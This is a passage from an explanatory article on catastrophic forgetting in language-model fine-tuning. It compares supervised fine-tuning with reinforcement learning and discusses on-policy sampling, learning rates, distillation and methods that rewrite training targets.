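In that digit test, the model had to indicate whether a digit was odd or even, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct. The researchers could therefore identify the correct labels that required the least change to the model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So imitation doesn't have to cause forgetting, but it does when its targets are needlessly far from what the model would write.

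They then tested whether the benefit came from on-policy data or from learning what to avoid. Sampling from the current model and imitating only the correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers but took none of its texts from the current model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit on-policy data. Two of their tests of unrelated abilities measured safety, because fine-tuning often erodes safe behaviour. The table gives results in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For SFT, the model was trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

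| Task in training | Gain from SFT | Average loss elsewhere | Gain from reinforcement learning | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A loss of nearly 40 points after training on harmless general-knowledge questions suggests that narrow SFT can have broad effects. The averages don't show how much of the loss concerned safety, and they measure lost abilities, not bad behaviour the model learned. Qwen 2.5 7B lost less, between 5.6 and 29.2 points.

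Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most tests, so the penalty did not explain why the model kept its old abilities. Fresh data seemed to matter more. A model that imitated correct answers sampled once, before training, still forgot a lot, but it forgot little or nothing when it drew new samples at the start of each pass through the data. With new samples, it also performed at least about as well as it did after SFT on the larger model's answers.

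The account based on distance doesn't easily explain this. Filtered samples from the starting model follow exactly the nearest acceptable distribution, as in the example with summaries A and B, so imitating them should do little damage. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. One possible explanation is that SFT on a fixed set of samples goes beyond matching the distribution they came from and memorises the individual texts, which new samples would prevent.

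Another factor is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Chen and colleagues used a fairly high one for SFT by default. A rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) focuses on the learning rate. It studies distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either model can write the training texts, so researchers can change the source of the texts and keep everything else the same.

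The best accuracy was almost the same with the student's texts (72%) as with the teacher's (73%). At the lower learning rate, performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of who wrote the texts. The student's own texts helped it more with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

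These results show that effects attributed to the data in earlier comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning may have come from the training settings. They don't show that the source of the data never matters. Each teacher came from the same model family as its student and supplied a full set of probabilities for every token. A person's summary is likely to be further from what the model would write, and it supplies only the chosen word at each position.

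*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting during SFT to particular target words. Suppose the target word has a probability of 0.01. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred words, SFT raises the target's raw score and lowers each of the others slightly. If the model instead gives 0.98 to one wrong word, SFT pushes that word's score down almost as hard as it pushes the target's up. The loss is 4.61 in both cases, but only the second target contradicts a confident prediction. Ignoring such targets during training almost eliminated forgetting in the paper's tests. However, it would also ignore the most valuable human corrections, which are those made when a model is confidently wrong.

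A gentler approach changes the targets but keeps the same loss. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) starts from an expert's answer and repeatedly rewrites it in words the model is more likely to produce.

1. Propose a rewritten answer $y'$ in place of the current one, *y*, and reject it if it loses the expert's content or reaches a wrong conclusion.
2. Otherwise accept it with probability

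$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi_0(y')\,\kappa(y \mid y')}{\pi_0(y)\,\kappa(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

3. Repeat, then use the final version as the target for SFT.

Here κ is the probability of proposing one version from the other. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, a rewrite that is more probable under the model always replaces the current answer, and one that is half as probable replaces it half the time. On average over possible answers, no step moves the distribution of targets further from the model. In a test on chemistry questions, SFT on the rewritten answers led to more learning and less forgetting than SFT on the originals. It also outperformed a method that trains on the model's own outputs.

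Nobody in these studies tried this on summaries, but the refinements in ILF are a rough precedent. They also expressed a person's point in a model's wording, and they worked at least as well for training as better summaries that people had written from scratch. Both methods depend on a judge to confirm that the rewritten text still has the right meaning.

Expert answers also provide solutions that reinforcement learning may never find. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, eight attempts will all fail 99.2% of the time, leaving nothing to reinforce. A model trained by imitation can learn from the expert's solution straight away.

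On-policy data therefore explains part of SFT's disadvantage, and the size of the updates and the variety of the training data explain part of the rest. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) similarly argues that likelihood training does damage when it makes large updates on texts unlike those the model goes on to produce, rather than being harmful in itself. But almost all of these experiments scored answers with a program or a fixed answer key, whereas a person or a learned model judges summaries. For a summariser, drawing fresh samples each round may preserve old abilities but also let the judge's mistakes affect training again.

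### Imitation in current practice

SFT remains a common first stage, followed by preference training or reinforcement learning. Raghavendra and colleagues describe this as the usual sequence for leading models and cite Llama 3 and Tülu 3, both of which were also trained with DPO. For reasoning models, reinforcement learning often rewards answers that a program can verify.

Models now write many of the targets used for imitation. Chen and colleagues say that when no human answers are available, the typical first step is to sample answers from the model, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. Piskorz and colleagues describe distillation from a strong model to a weaker one as especially prominent, and Lin and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B was trained partly this way. Cost is one reason. In February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each worked mathematics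 solution by GPT-4o, hundreds of times less than the estimates they cite for an example written by a person. Reusing the stronger model's texts also takes less compute than generating new ones from the weaker model throughout training.

A student that copies a model trained by RLHF learns human preferences second-hand, along with any errors in the reward used to train that model. It may also pick up habits that nobody chose. Piskorz and colleagues found that students took on less of the teacher's incidental style when they trained on text they had generated themselves, using the reverse KL divergence, which penalises outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability.
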